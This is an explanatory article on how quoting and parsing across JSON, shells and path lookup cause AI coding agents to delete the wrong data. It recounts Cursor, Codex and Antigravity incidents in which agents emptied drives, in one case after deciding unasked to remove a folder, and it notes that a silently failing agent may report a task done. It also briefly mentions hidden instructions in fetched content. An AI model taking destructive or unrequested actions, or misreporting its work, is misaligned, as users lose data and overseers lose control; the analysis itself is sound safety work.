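# Ambiguous command interfaces and unintended destruction by AI agents

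## How an agent's instruction becomes an action on a computer

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. Agents that work on a computer, for instance to write software or tidy up files, act mostly by writing text commands. Several programs interpret each command in turn before anything changes on the disk, and each program has its own rules for what a space, a quotation mark or an asterisk means. If one of them interprets the command differently from what the agent meant, a command to remove one folder can remove a different one or empty a drive. An action is destructive if it removes or overwrites data and can't easily be undone.

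Developers let agents run text commands because one command tool can do the work of hundreds of separate tools. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that a Brazilian software company made for its own developers. The paper calls the command tool the agent's most useful tool and also its most dangerous. The agent uses it to run tests, build programs and handle version control, but can also use it to delete whatever the developer could delete. Destructive commands were among the failures that came up repeatedly during development.

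### The programs between the model and the disk

A model only produces text, so when it writes a command as a tool call, the program around it, called the harness, has to run the command and return the output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call. After running a call, the harness adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, perhaps hundreds of times for a single user request. Bolin also uses the word "agent" for the harness, but the distinction between the model and the program that executes its commands matters here.

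A tool call is a message in a fixed format in which the model names a tool and gives its arguments. The format is usually JSON, a notation for named fields and their values. In Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the call has a free-text field for the command and another field that restarts the session. OpenAI's *Shell* works in the same way and runs commands either in a container that OpenAI hosts or on the developer's own machine. Zup's agent adds a step, in which a server relays each call over the network to a client program on the developer's computer, where the real project files are.

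The command text then goes to a shell, a program that interprets text as commands and starts other programs. Bash is the usual example on Linux; Windows has PowerShell and the older Command Prompt (cmd.exe). To delete a folder, Bash starts a separate program, `rm`, and passes it an argument list, also called argv. Ubuntu's published version of the Linux manual describes argv as an array of strings that the new program receives as its command-line arguments. By convention, the first string is the program's own file name. The list matters more than the original text because `rm` receives only the list.

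Some of those strings are paths, which name files or folders by their place in the tree of folders. A path that begins with a slash starts at the root, the top of the tree. Any other path starts at the working directory, the running program's current folder.

### One request, two commands

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete a folder called "old notes". The working directory is `/home/ana/project`. It contains `old notes` and also a folder called `notes`, with the notes that the user still needs. There is no folder called `old`. The model can write the call with quotation marks around the name or without them:

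```
{"command": "rm -r \"old notes\""}
{"command": "rm -r old notes"}
```

The backslashes in the first line are part of JSON's syntax. JSON uses quotation marks to show where a text value begins and ends, so a quotation mark inside the value needs a backslash before it. Bolin's sample call from Codex stores the whole set of arguments as a string inside another JSON object, so the name would be written there as `\\\"old notes\\\"`. Both calls above are valid because the format requires the command to be text but doesn't restrict what that text does.

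The harness decodes the JSON and obtains the command itself:

```
rm -r "old notes"
rm -r old notes
```

In Anthropic's example harness, the program writes this line into the input of a Bash process that has been running since the start of the session. It adds a second command that prints a random marker, and collects everything Bash prints until the marker appears.

Now the shell reads the line. GNU's *Shell Operation*, part of the manual for Bash, gives the order of events. Bash breaks the input into words and operators according to its quoting rules, groups them into commands, performs expansions, sets up any redirection of input or output, and only then executes the command. The two versions part at the first of these steps. A space between quotation marks is an ordinary character, whereas a bare space ends a word:

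```
[rm] [-r] ["old notes"]
[rm] [-r] [old] [notes]
```

Expansion is the replacement of a tilde, wildcard or variable by other text before a program starts. Neither command contains any of these, so the words pass through almost unchanged. What remains is to take off the quotation marks, which GNU's *Shell Expansions* puts last in the order. `rm` therefore starts with one of these argument lists:

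```
["rm", "-r", "old notes"]
["rm", "-r", "old", "notes"]
```

The first list no longer has the quotation marks, and nothing in the second shows that `old` and `notes` were once a single name. `rm` therefore cannot recover what the agent meant by the space. Running a command does not strictly require a shell. In OpenAI's *Local shell*, an older tool, the command reaches the harness already split into an argument list. Bolin's account of Codex mixes the two designs, with the tool definition declaring the command as a list and the sample call passing it as a single string.

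`rm` then interprets its arguments again. It treats `-r` as an option because of the leading dash, and the rest as names of things to remove. A file whose name begins with a dash therefore needs special handling, and *rm(1)*, the program's manual page, gives two ways to write the command (Rubin, MacKenzie and colleagues, 2026).

Last, the operating system looks up each path. The procedure is in the Linux man-pages project's *path_resolution(7)* (2026). Neither version begins with a slash, so lookup starts at the working directory, which `rm` inherited from the shell. The system then goes through the path one component at a time. If a folder along the way is a symbolic link, an entry that points to another place in the tree, lookup continues from that other place. The file or folder at the end of all this quoting, expansion and lookup is the resolved target:

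```
/home/ana/project/old notes
/home/ana/project/old   and   /home/ana/project/notes
```

With the name in quotation marks, `rm` deletes the folder that the user wanted gone. Without them, it fails to find `old`, reports "No such file or directory", then goes on to the next argument and deletes the current notes, leaving `old notes` in place. The harness sends the error message back to the model, which gives the agent a reason to check again, but the current notes have already been deleted.

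### Where the command starts from

The same command can act on different files or folders under different harnesses, because the harness sets the working directory. Anthropic's *Bash tool* keeps one Bash process alive between calls, so if an agent moves into a folder named `archive` in one call and deletes `"old notes"` in the next, the target is `archive/old notes`.

Claude Code, the same company's coding agent, follows different rules and runs each command in a separate process. Anthropic specifies that in the main session, a change of directory carries over to the next call only if the command ran in the foreground, ended without an error and finished inside the project or another folder that the user has added. If the command ends outside those folders, the harness returns to the project directory and adds a line about the reset to the result. In a subagent, a helper to which the main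 agent delegates part of the job, a change of directory never carries over. A subagent that made the two calls just described would delete `old notes` in the project directory, not the copy in `archive`.

Harnesses give the model some information about the setting in which its commands run. Codex puts the working directory and the name of the user's shell into a message at the start of the conversation, and adds a new message if the directory changes. Other parts of the setting are harder for a model to see. Claude Code loads the aliases in the user's shell configuration. An alias is a short name that the shell replaces with another command, so if the user has redefined `rm`, the agent's `rm` runs the redefinition.

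### What deletion from a shell does

A person who deletes a folder in a file manager can usually recover it, because the file manager moves it to a recycle bin or trash can. Ramendik, Faure and colleagues (2014), who wrote the common specification for trash cans on Linux desktops, distinguish this "trashing" from "erasing". Trashing moves the file to a special folder and records its original location and the time of deletion, so that the desktop can restore it. Erasing unlinks the file, which removes its entry from the file system and frees the space.

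`rm` erases. The most that its manual page offers afterwards is that someone with enough expertise or time might recover some of the contents. Windows works in a similar way, because there too a program has to ask for the bin. According to Microsoft, one of the system's standard functions for file operations deletes permanently unless the calling program sets a flag that allows undoing. The Command Prompt does not use the Recycle Bin at all, as the advice site Ask Leo! explains in *Why Aren’t Deleted Files Always Moved into the Recycle Bin?*

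This is a convention more than a technical limit, since Ramendik and colleagues intended command-line programs to be able to use the trash as well. They write that desktop users do not expect anything they delete to be permanently gone. A user who tells an agent to "delete" a folder may well expect to be able to recover it, but the agent's `rm` deletes it permanently.

Command options can increase the damage or remove a warning. Recursive deletion removes a folder and everything inside it, including all subfolders. `rm` does this with `-r` and by default does not delete folders. The Windows command `rd` uses `/s`, and PowerShell's `Remove-Item` uses `-Recurse`. The loss depends on how much the wrong target contains, so a one-character typo can delete as much as a completely mistaken command.

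Forced deletion means different things in different shells. For `rm`, the `-f` option suppresses all confirmation prompts and any errors about names that do not exist. Petri's *How to Delete Files Using PowerShell* demonstrates that `-Force` in PowerShell makes the command delete hidden and read-only files that it otherwise would not delete. According to Microsoft's documentation, the `/q` (quiet) option of `rd` works only with `/s`, and together they delete the whole directory tree without asking for confirmation.

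The force option makes the unquoted command from the example worse by suppressing the error about the missing `old`. `rm -rf old notes` deletes the current notes and prints nothing, just as a correct deletion would. Unless the agent lists the folder afterwards, it has no evidence that anything went wrong and will probably report the task as done.

Even without `-f`, `rm` prompts before removing a write-protected file only if its input is a terminal, which roughly means a person is at a keyboard. Anthropic's example harness feeds Bash through a pipe, a channel from one program to another, so leaving out `-f` does not make `rm` prompt. Other options make `rm` always prompt, but an unanswered prompt can block the session, and Anthropic lists commands that wait for typed input among those the session cannot run. Agents therefore have a practical reason to prefer forms of a command that don't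 prompt.

*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, describes shell work as a cycle in which the user writes a command, runs it, inspects the effect and reverts it if it was wrong. A model makes writing the command easier, but *NaSh* argues that it makes inspecting and reverting harder, because the user no longer follows the exact logic of what ran and may notice a mistake only much later. If the command erased files, the user cannot simply undo it and has to depend on a backup.

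### Which failures come from the interface

The command interface causes some of the data destruction by agents. A failure belongs to the interface when the agent meant something harmless but the command resolved to a different target from the one the agent intended. The agent's intent can be inferred from the user's request and from what the model wrote before the call, which often names the folder. The missing quotation marks and a correct command run in the wrong working directory are both clear cases. The model could have avoided either mistake by writing more carefully, but both still count as interface failures because the programs that ran the text interpreted it differently from how the agent meant it.

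Harmful goals and bad plans are different problems from ambiguous commands, because the command may act on exactly the target the agent chose. If an agent wrongly concludes that nobody needs the folder `old notes` and deletes it with a correctly quoted command, no improvement to the shell would have prevented the loss.

Vague requests can lead to the same result. Gyawali and colleagues consider an instruction to delete all log files in `/logs` and ask whether it covers subfolders, what counts as a log file, and what should happen to hidden files. An agent may answer these questions differently from the user and then write a command that correctly carries out its own interpretation. In that case, the misunderstanding arises between the user and the agent, before any program reads the command.

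Attackers can also plant instructions. OpenAI warns in *Shell* that material an agent fetches from the network may contain hidden text meant to manipulate the model. If the agent obeys such text and deletes a folder, the error occurred when the model treated the text as an instruction, even if the shell interpreted the resulting command correctly.

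## What makes a command ambiguous

When the agent wrote `rm -r old notes`, it meant one folder named `old notes`, but Bash passed `old` and `notes` to `rm` as two separate names. Writing a command is a kind of encoding and running it is a kind of decoding, so the notation computer scientists use for messages between programs can also define an ambiguous command exactly.

### The condition for a faithful interface

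Let *a* be the action that the agent intends, for example removing `/home/ana/project/old notes` and nothing else. The agent encodes this action as a text, *e(a)*. The chain of interpreters, *d*, decodes the text into an action on the disk. The interface is faithful for this action when

*d(e(a)) = a*

*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011) uses almost the same notation for messages between programs. It starts from Claude Shannon's 1948 model of communication, in which a sender encodes a message as a signal and a receiver decodes it. If the receiver decodes a different message from the one the sender encoded, it may do something the sender did not expect.

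In the "old notes" example, *d* runs from the harness's JSON decoder through Bash and `rm` to the operating system's path lookup. The agent must prepare the text for these steps in reverse order, adding the quotation marks for Bash first and the backslashes for JSON second. A mistake at any step usually reaches the disk, and each added interpreter is another place where the condition can fail.

The way an agent encodes commands can also make it impossible for an interpreter to always recover what the agent meant. An agent that never uses quotation marks writes `rm -r old notes` both to remove one folder called `old notes` and to remove two folders called `old` and `notes`. No interpreter can be right in both cases, because it receives the same text each time.

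A command is ambiguous if it can be read in at least two ways that lead to different actions. The readings that count are the agent's own and any that the interpreters' rules allow, given what the agent knows about the machine. An ambiguous command can still do the right thing if the interpreters happen to read it as the agent does. The agent counts as a reader here, much as *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, treats a person looking at a screen as one more parser that can misread the data.

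### Five cases to keep apart

A grammar can allow two parses of the same text. *Parsing [S]hell* (Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2018) quotes a passage about such a case from POSIX, the common standard for Unix shells. A dollar sign followed by two opening parentheses can begin either a calculation or a command whose output the shell inserts into the line. In `rm $((pick))`, `pick` could therefore be a variable that holds a number or a program that prints a file name. POSIX requires the shell to try the calculation first, so `rm` receives the number even if the agent meant to run the program.

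Two programs can also parse one text differently, which is a parser differential. Suppose a tool call contains the same field twice:

```
{"path": "old notes", "path": "notes"}
```

The JSON standard recommends unique names within an object but does not require them, and Ali and Smith report that parsers differ on which value they keep when a name is repeated. If the program that asks for approval keeps the first value and the program that deletes keeps the last, the user approves deleting one folder and loses another. The unquoted `rm -r old notes` is also a parser differential, because the agent treats `old notes` as one name and the shell treats it as two.

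Sometimes everyone agrees on the parse, but the effect depends on the state of the machine. Régis-Gianas and Treinen describe a bug in the script that removed a mail package from Debian, a Linux distribution:

```
find /etc/mail -maxdepth 1 -size 0 | xargs -r rm
```

The line finds everything of size zero directly inside `/etc/mail` and passes it to `rm`. Its author probably assumed that a folder never has size zero. One user's file system, btrfs, allows it, so `rm` received a folder, failed, and left the user unable to uninstall the package. On other machines, the shell parsed the line the same way and it worked.

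A request can be vague before any command exists. The instruction from Gyawali and colleagues to delete all log files in `/logs` fits both of these commands:

```
rm /logs/*.log
find /logs -name "*.log" -delete
```

With Bash's usual settings, the first command leaves subfolders and hidden files such as `.system.log` alone, while the second also deletes matching files that are hidden or in subfolders. Each command is unambiguous, but the request doesn't determine a single *a*, so the agent has to choose one. Gyawali and colleagues argue that ordinary programming encourages people to think such questions through, whereas with a prompt, they stay hidden until the user inspects the result.

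Finally, the agent may write a clear command with the wrong argument. If it confuses the two folders and writes `rm -r notes`, every program interprets the command as the agent meant it, and *d(e(a)) = a* holds. The mistake is in *a*, so the command is not ambiguous. It leaves the disk in the same state as the unquoted `rm -r old notes`, but the two errors need different remedies.

### Inputs as formal languages

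Sassaman and colleagues' report is a founding text of language-theoretic security, or LangSec. In LangSec, the valid inputs to a program form a formal language, which is a set of strings. A grammar is a set of rules that produces those strings. A parser decides whether a string belongs to the language and works out its structure, usually as a tree. LangSec's main principle is full recognition, which means that the program should parse the whole input and reject anything invalid before it acts on any part of it.

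Its second demand is that the language be simple, as measured by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the power of the machine needed to recognise them:

- A regular language, such as the set of all dates in a fixed format, needs only a machine with a fixed number of states.
- A context-free language allows nesting to any depth, such as brackets within brackets. Its parser needs a stack to keep track of what is still open.
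- In a context-sensitive language, one part can govern the structure of another, as when a field gives the length of the data after it.
- The most general class needs a Turing machine, the theoretical model of a general-purpose computer, and that machine may run forever on an invalid string.

Sassaman and colleagues want each input language to be as low in this ranking as its purpose allows, partly because two programs that exchange messages have to parse them alike. No algorithm can determine, for any two context-free grammars, whether they describe the same language. The standard proof relies on the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. A run that stops can be recorded as a string of the program's successive states. For any program, there is a context-free grammar that produces every string except the correct records of such a run. This is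 possible because a single error makes a record incorrect, and a parser with a stack can check for one error. The grammar produces all strings exactly when the program never stops, because only then are there no correct records to leave out. An algorithm that could compare this grammar with a grammar for all strings would therefore solve the halting problem.

Testing two parsers on many inputs may reveal a disagreement but cannot prove that they always agree. But for deterministic context-free languages, which a parser can read without guessing, an algorithm can determine whether any two grammars define the same language. LangSec's proponents therefore recommend staying within this class.

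Ali and Smith note that the negative result concerns only whether two grammars accept the same strings. To rule out parser differentials, the grammars must also build the same tree for each string, and an algorithm can check this stricter condition for all context-free grammars. It puts brackets around the output of every rule so that the string shows the tree. The bracketed grammars are deterministic and can be compared. This weakens the theoretical case against more complex formats, but it helps little with existing software, since many programs have no written grammar to compare. Ali and Smith found one parser, for example, that used the text-search command `grep` to look for a keyword in its input.

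For such programs, Sassaman and colleagues propose giving two implementations the same input and comparing the parse trees. They report that this method exposed serious flaws in web certificates. In one, the authority that signed a certificate read the site's name in full, while some browsers stopped at a null character in the middle and accepted the certificate for a different site. Sassaman and colleagues also consider chains in which one format is converted into another. In Ali and Smith's summary, a differential that passes through *n* formats has order *n* − 1. An agent's deletion goes through JSON, the shell language, an argument list and a path, so a misreading of the JSON that reaches the path has order three.

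### Error classes and Postel's principle

In *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, Momot, Bratus and colleagues sort violations of LangSec's rules into seven classes. They had network protocols and file formats in mind, but each class has a counterpart in shell commands.

| Error class | Counterpart in a shell command |
|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing (checks scattered through code that is already acting on the input) | `rm -r old notes` reports that `old` is missing and still deletes `notes` |
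| Input-handling code with more power than the input needs | A harness starts a full shell to run one program with fixed arguments |
| Input language more complex than deterministic context-free | An alias can change how the next line parses |
| Differing interpretations of the input language | If `x` holds `old notes`, `rm -r $x` normally passes two names in Bash and one in zsh, another shell |
| Incomplete specification | POSIX leaves some shell behaviour open |
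| Overloaded field | One argument list holds both options and file names, and a leading dash marks an option |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | `rm -f` silently skips names that do not exist |

The first row shows how full recognition could have helped the user in the example. If `rm` had checked that every name existed before removing anything, the missing `old` would have stopped the command and the current notes would have survived.

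To estimate how much such errors matter, Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities that affected OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that a design without the seven errors would have prevented 35 of them. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input. The other 12 vulnerabilities mostly involved cryptography or the timing of simultaneous operations. These judgements come from advocates of this design approach and concern a library under constant attack, so they are not an estimate of how often agents' commands go wrong.

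LangSec also revises the advice of Jon Postel, who edited the early internet standards and told programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. The advice helped imperfect programs work together. Sassaman and colleagues object that it makes parsing less consistent, because a program that accepts faulty input has to guess what the sender meant, and another program may guess differently. Momot and colleagues want programs to be "definite" about what they accept. If a program must accept faulty messages from another program, its developers should add those messages to the specification so that everyone reads them the same way.

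A strict parser would not catch missing quotation marks, because `rm -r old notes` is a valid command to delete two paths, `old` and `notes`. Sassaman and colleagues describe the same problem with command injection, a flaw in which text meant as data becomes part of a command. A database query can be valid even though the application should never send it. They propose accepting only the part of the language that the application needs. For deletion, that could mean a tool that takes exactly one path.

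### Why a shell command resists reading in advance

A program that could work out a command's full effect from its text could catch mistakes before they did any damage. The shell makes this hard, and in some cases impossible. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, define the language precisely enough that their definition itself runs as a shell. Most programming languages evaluate an expression by evaluating its parts. The shell instead treats the parts as strings and expands them in four stages:

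1. It replaces tildes and variables, inserts the output of commands and does arithmetic.
2. It splits the results into separate words.
3. It replaces wildcards with the names of matching files.
4. It removes the quotation marks.

The first stage, replacement, can require running a program. In `rm $(pick)`, the shell must run `pick` to find out what `rm` should delete, so no one can know the argument list from the text alone. Splitting comes after replacement, so the number of arguments depends on what a variable contains. What a wildcard matches depends on the files present when the shell expands it. For this reason, Greenberg and Blatt's grammar does not treat the asterisk as a special code.

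The shell also executes each command before it reads the next, and earlier commands can change how it reads later ones. Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen (2017), in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, give an example along these lines:

```
if ./check; then alias each="for"; else alias each=""; fi
each i in a b; do echo $i; done
```

The second line is a loop if the program `check` succeeds and a syntax error if it fails. No algorithm can predict whether an arbitrary program will succeed, so none can parse every shell script without running it. The `eval` command creates a similar problem because it joins its arguments into a new command and runs it, and the text of that command may not exist until the script is running.

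The POSIX standard also leaves some shell behaviour open. Greenberg and Blatt count 70 places relevant to the shell where it calls behaviour "unspecified" and 17 where it calls it "undefined", so shells can differ and still conform. While testing their definition, they found bugs in four shells, including Bash, and in the standard.

These results describe the worst case, and ordinary scripts are easier. Jeannerod and colleagues built a parser that never runs the script, and it succeeded on 99.9% of 31,521 scripts that install or remove Debian packages. Package maintainers write such scripts for repeated use, so the figure may not apply to the commands that agents improvise. It still suggests that tricks with aliases are rare and that a checker can usually recover a command's structure.

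Knowing a command's structure is not enough to predict its effect. *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization* (2020) analyses 2.2 million alias definitions. Its parser could apply the shell's quoting rules, which are the same for every command, but had to treat each remaining piece as an argument because every program interprets its arguments differently. To predict effects, an analyser also needs a description of what must be true before each command runs and what will be true afterwards. *Caruca* (2025) derives such descriptions automatically by running commands and recording the changes they make to the file system. In *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues consider the effects of shell programs hard to predict even with good descriptions, because they depend on outside programs, the state of the machine and the shell's expansions.

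An analyser can avoid part of the problem by waiting until the script is running. Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues, in *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, wanted to speed up scripts by running parts of them side by side, and variables and inserted output made this difficult too. Their system alternates between running the script and analysing it, so it can use the current state of the shell and the file system. An approval check could likewise judge a command after the shell has expanded it, when the file names are known.

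### Does a theory of attacks apply to accidents?

One could conclude that LangSec is irrelevant to an agent with no malicious intent, such as one tidying a folder, because the theory grew out of the study of attacks. Sassaman and colleagues themselves write that differences between parsers remain "masked" in non-malicious exchanges. Most of the eighteen examples in Ali and Smith's survey depend on input that someone crafted to exploit a difference.

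But parsers can disagree about an ordinary file name too. Suppose the agent wants to remove every folder whose name begins with "old" and writes:

```
find . -maxdepth 1 -name "old*" | xargs rm -r
```

The quotation marks are correct, and `find` prints the one matching name, `./old notes`. `xargs`, which turns text into arguments for another program, splits its input at spaces as well as line breaks, so it runs `rm` on `./old` and `notes`, which deletes the current notes again. Both programs work as documented, but `find` writes one name per line and `xargs` reads one name per word, so `xargs` splits any name that contains a space. Both programs also have an option to separate names with a null character, which no file name can contain, and using both options keeps every name intact.

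Sergey Bratus, one of LangSec's founders, gives a reason for the approach that applies even without an attacker. In Farrow (2020), *Interview with Sergey Bratus*, he says that safety in any kind of engineering comes from predictability. A system with several components is predictable only if they all interpret messages the same way, and designers tend to assume this without checking. He adds that the code that writes output matters as much as the code that reads input. For agents, this means how a model writes a command deserves as much attention as how the shell reads it.

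The objection is still right about frequency. An attacker searches for input that two parsers parse differently, whereas an agent encounters such input only if the user's file names happen to contain it. Spaces in file names are common and malformed characters are rare, so a developer who wants to prevent accidents should start with quoting and word splitting, even if rarer parsing differences matter more to an attacker.

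Some of the five cases are outside the theory. Sassaman and colleagues set aside situations where programs decode a message correctly but respond with different actions. That excludes the Debian bug and a correct `rm -r notes` run in the wrong working directory. Ali and Smith suggest extending the theory with grammars that include rules about meaning as well as form. In one of their examples, two web servers parse a request identically, but only one acts on a header that changes what kind of request it is. Such a grammar could cover the header, but an agent could not learn from it which files are on the disk when the command runs. Vague requests and wrong arguments are even further outside the theory, which takes the sender's message as given and covers only whether it arrives intact.

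## Quotation marks that pass through several shells

In the "old notes" example, a missing pair of quotation marks cost the user one folder. On Windows, quotation marks that two shells interpreted differently have cost users most of a drive. It happened on 28 July 2026 in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. A subagent had converted an Excel file to text and wanted to remove the temporary folder it had used, so it ran:

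```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\""
```

This command ran for roughly 40 seconds, during which Windows's journal of changes to the drive recorded about 210,000 deletions. It deleted almost everything on the D: drive except files that running programs had locked. The user published the details on Cursor's forum, in *Agent Shell* (Aleksey_Nm, 2026).

Two shells parse that line. `cmd /c` starts the Command Prompt, cmd.exe, which runs the text after `/c` and then exits. `rmdir` is another name for `rd`, a command built into cmd.exe. The outer shell was almost certainly PowerShell, though it isn't identified in the log. In *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, Cursor staff blamed quoting between PowerShell and cmd.exe after a later version of the editor deleted about 80 GB from another user's drive.

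### How a backslash becomes a target

The agent was trying to pass cmd.exe a single instruction that contained a quoted path, so it put quotation marks inside quotation marks, with a backslash before each inner one to mark it as part of the text. JSON and Bash accept this. So do many Windows programs, since Microsoft's *Parsing C Command-Line Arguments* gives the same rule for C programs. PowerShell's escape character is the backtick, and Microsoft's *about_Parsing* notes that PowerShell does not recognise the backslash as an escape character.

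PowerShell therefore takes the first inner quotation mark as the end of the string. The string now contains `rmdir /s /q \`, including the backslash that was supposed to protect the mark. Next comes the path, outside any quotation marks. The two marks at the very end form an empty string, which adds nothing. PowerShell ends up with these pieces:

```
[cmd] [/c] [rmdir /s /q \] [d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\]
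```

Microsoft's page doesn't specify whether text directly after a closing quotation mark starts a new argument. If it didn't, the backslash and the path would have formed `\d:\Cursor_Projects\...`, which isn't a valid Windows path, and the command would have failed without deleting anything. The size of the loss suggests that they were parsed as separate arguments.

A Windows program starts with a single command line instead of an argument list, so PowerShell joins the pieces again with spaces between them and puts quotation marks around any piece that contains a space:

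```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \" d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\
```

Now cmd.exe has to decide what to do with the quotation marks. According to Microsoft's *cmd*, it keeps them only under several conditions, one of which is that the text between them is the name of an executable file. `rmdir /s /q \` is not, so cmd.exe removes the opening and closing marks and keeps whatever follows:

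```
rmdir /s /q \ d:\Cursor_Projects\quiz-check\_tmp_xlsx_inspect\
```

`rmdir` receives two targets, a bare backslash and then the folder the agent meant. Microsoft's syntax for the command shows a single path, but in practice `rmdir` accepts several and processes them in order, so it starts with the backslash. According to Microsoft's *File path formats on Windows systems*, a path that begins with a separator and has no drive letter starts from the root of the current drive. The shell's working directory was on D:, so `\` meant the whole D: drive.

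The accident was possible because the backslash, which the agent used to escape quotation marks, also separates folders in Windows paths. A leftover backslash is therefore a complete path, and it refers to the root of the drive. The agent didn't need the inner quotation marks, because the path contained no spaces or special characters. `cmd /c rmdir /s /q` followed by the plain path would have removed only the one folder.

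### The same command on a C: drive

Six weeks earlier, on 15 June 2026, another Cursor user had asked the agent to move a project folder from the desktop to the D: drive. The move worked, but the agent then tried, without being asked, to delete the empty folder left behind, and wrote a command with the same nested quotation marks. About 200 GB disappeared from the C: drive, including most of the installed software, and the user had to reinstall Windows.

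Cursor's data folder survived, and the user backed it up before reinstalling, so *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive* (2026) quotes the stored command, the agent's reasoning and part of the output. The harmful backslashes were still in the stored command after the JSON had been decoded. The command also has a semicolon between the deletion and a second command. PowerShell uses semicolons to separate commands, which supports the view that it parsed the line first.

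The agent had described the command as "Force remove empty Desktop folder via cmd", which was what it intended to do. A person who had to approve the command would have seen that description next to a path that looked correct. In the discussion of a third Cursor deletion, *Serious data loss after Cursor Agent mis-executed rmdir /s /q on Windows*, a Cursor staff member agreed that reviewing commands does not catch this case well, because the change of target isn't visible until the command runs.

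In June nobody had the chance to review the shell command, because the user had turned on automatic running of commands. The log records no decision by the user on this command, even though it could empty a drive. It does record that the user accepted the agent's previous step, which used Cursor's separate tool for deleting named files. Cursor's record of files deleted by AI covers only that tool, so the loss of 200 GB does not appear in it.

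### What the error messages rule out

The people who reported these deletions disagree about the cause. The user in June blamed cmd.exe for stripping the outer quotation marks and leaving a damaged path. Cmd.exe does strip them, but stripping cannot remove `c:\Users` from the front of a path or insert a space between the backslash and the path. If cmd.exe had received the agent's text unchanged, the backslash would still have been attached to the quoted path after the stripping.

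The error messages also suggest that the target was a lone backslash, not `C:\` as the June report says. The 95 KB of output from June consists of lines that begin `\PROGRA~1\CMAKE_~1\`, followed by "access denied" in Chinese. `rmdir` begins each path it prints with the path it was given, so a deletion that started from `C:\` should have printed `C:\PROGRA~1`. The July errors had the same form, with paths such as `\CursorData` and `\System Volume Information`.

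The harm in the July command came from the backslash before the drive letter. Aleksey_Nm instead blamed a trailing backslash, which can escape the closing quotation mark in a path such as `"D:\folder\"` when a program follows the C rule. But the path in the July command did not end in a backslash, because the one that seems to end it is part of the escaped quotation mark.

The same report also lists the working directory as a cause, because the shell was inside the folder it was deleting. Microsoft's documentation says that `rd` cannot delete the current directory and reports that another process is using it. This explains why the temporary folder remained, which the agent took for an ordinary failed cleanup, but not why the deletion began at the root.

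The remaining explanation is PowerShell's treatment of the backslash, which news reports gave as the cause of a similar deletion by Codex in February. Microsoft's documentation supports this explanation, and the error paths match it. The stripping by cmd.exe happens later in the same chain. Cursor staff told Aleksey_Nm that the user's reading of the cause was right, but they confirmed only that this nested quoting can send a deletion to the drive root, which is common to all the explanations.

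PowerShell's developers have also had trouble passing quotation marks to other programs. A preview of version 7.2 tried putting a backslash before each inner mark. According to the bug report *Experimental feature PSNativeCommandArgumentPassing breaks cmd /c calls with embedded double quotes*, this is generally correct but wrong for `cmd /c`, which needs the old behaviour. Version 7.3 changed the method for most programs but kept the old one for cmd.exe. A newer PowerShell would not have saved either drive, because PowerShell closed the string in the wrong place before it passed anything on.

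The nested command can be written correctly with backticks, which Microsoft gives as the way to make PowerShell treat double quotation marks literally. The inner marks then reach cmd.exe intact. But the writer has to know which shell reads the line first and what the next one will do with the result. Azure CLI's *quoting-issues-with-powershell.md*, a guide for people who type cloud commands by hand, tells them to account for both shells' parsing, since a symbol has to survive both rounds to get through.

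### The Codex deletions

In the February case, a user asked Codex, running GPT-5.3, for a PowerShell script to remove Python's cache folders, and lost the contents of an F: drive, including project files. Backups restored some of the data. Gizmochina's *Single character in AI generated script wipes developers hard drive* (2026) and Herter (2026), in *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error*, trace the loss to a backslash before a quotation mark in a command that PowerShell passed to cmd.exe. Both rely on the user's Reddit post, so they don't independently confirm each other, and neither reproduces the error output. Gizmochina describes the path as reduced to a backslash. If the command was processed in the same way as the July one, the path survived as a second target, though this made no difference to the outcome.

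In spring 2026 a Codex user on Windows reported a smaller loss that is harder to explain. The agent wanted to delete a test folder called `qa,comma` and ran:

```
cmd /c "rmdir /s /q \"qa,comma\""
```

The command timed out after about 14 seconds. The workspace folder was still there, but almost everything in it was gone. In *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, the user hypothesizes that the folder name got lost between the shells and that `rmdir` fell back on `.`, the current directory. Microsoft's documentation is evidence against this, because `rmdir` requires a path and should have stopped with an error if its only path was lost.

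If this command is read in the same way as the July one, it also gives `rmdir` a bare backslash, followed by `qa,comma\`. The comma is a further problem because cmd.exe treats it as a special character that needs quotation marks, and those are gone. But under that reading, the command would have deleted from the root of the E: drive, which held the workspace, and the user describes losses only in the workspace. The timeout may have cut the deletion short. Or Codex's Windows sandbox, described in Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, may have been on and allowed changes only in the workspace. The report doesn't establish what the target became, so the case shows only that the risky form of command was used.

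In March, users reported larger losses in the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, including one of about 370 GB, another of 700 GB and a third of 240 GB. Several had switched on full access, and OpenAI warns that in this mode Codex is not limited to the project folder and may destroy data unintentionally. OpenAI staff asked for logs and command histories, but in at least two cases the deletion had removed the local logs too. Nested quoting may have caused some of these losses, but without the commands no one can distinguish it from a wrong path or a badly planned cleanup. The thread therefore can't be used to estimate how common the quoting fault is.

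### Antigravity's account of itself

Google's Antigravity, a programming environment built around agents, deleted a user's D: drive in late 2025. The user, a photographer and graphic designer, was building a program to sort photos and needed the project's cache cleared. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* attributes the deletion to Turbo mode, which runs commands without asking for confirmation.

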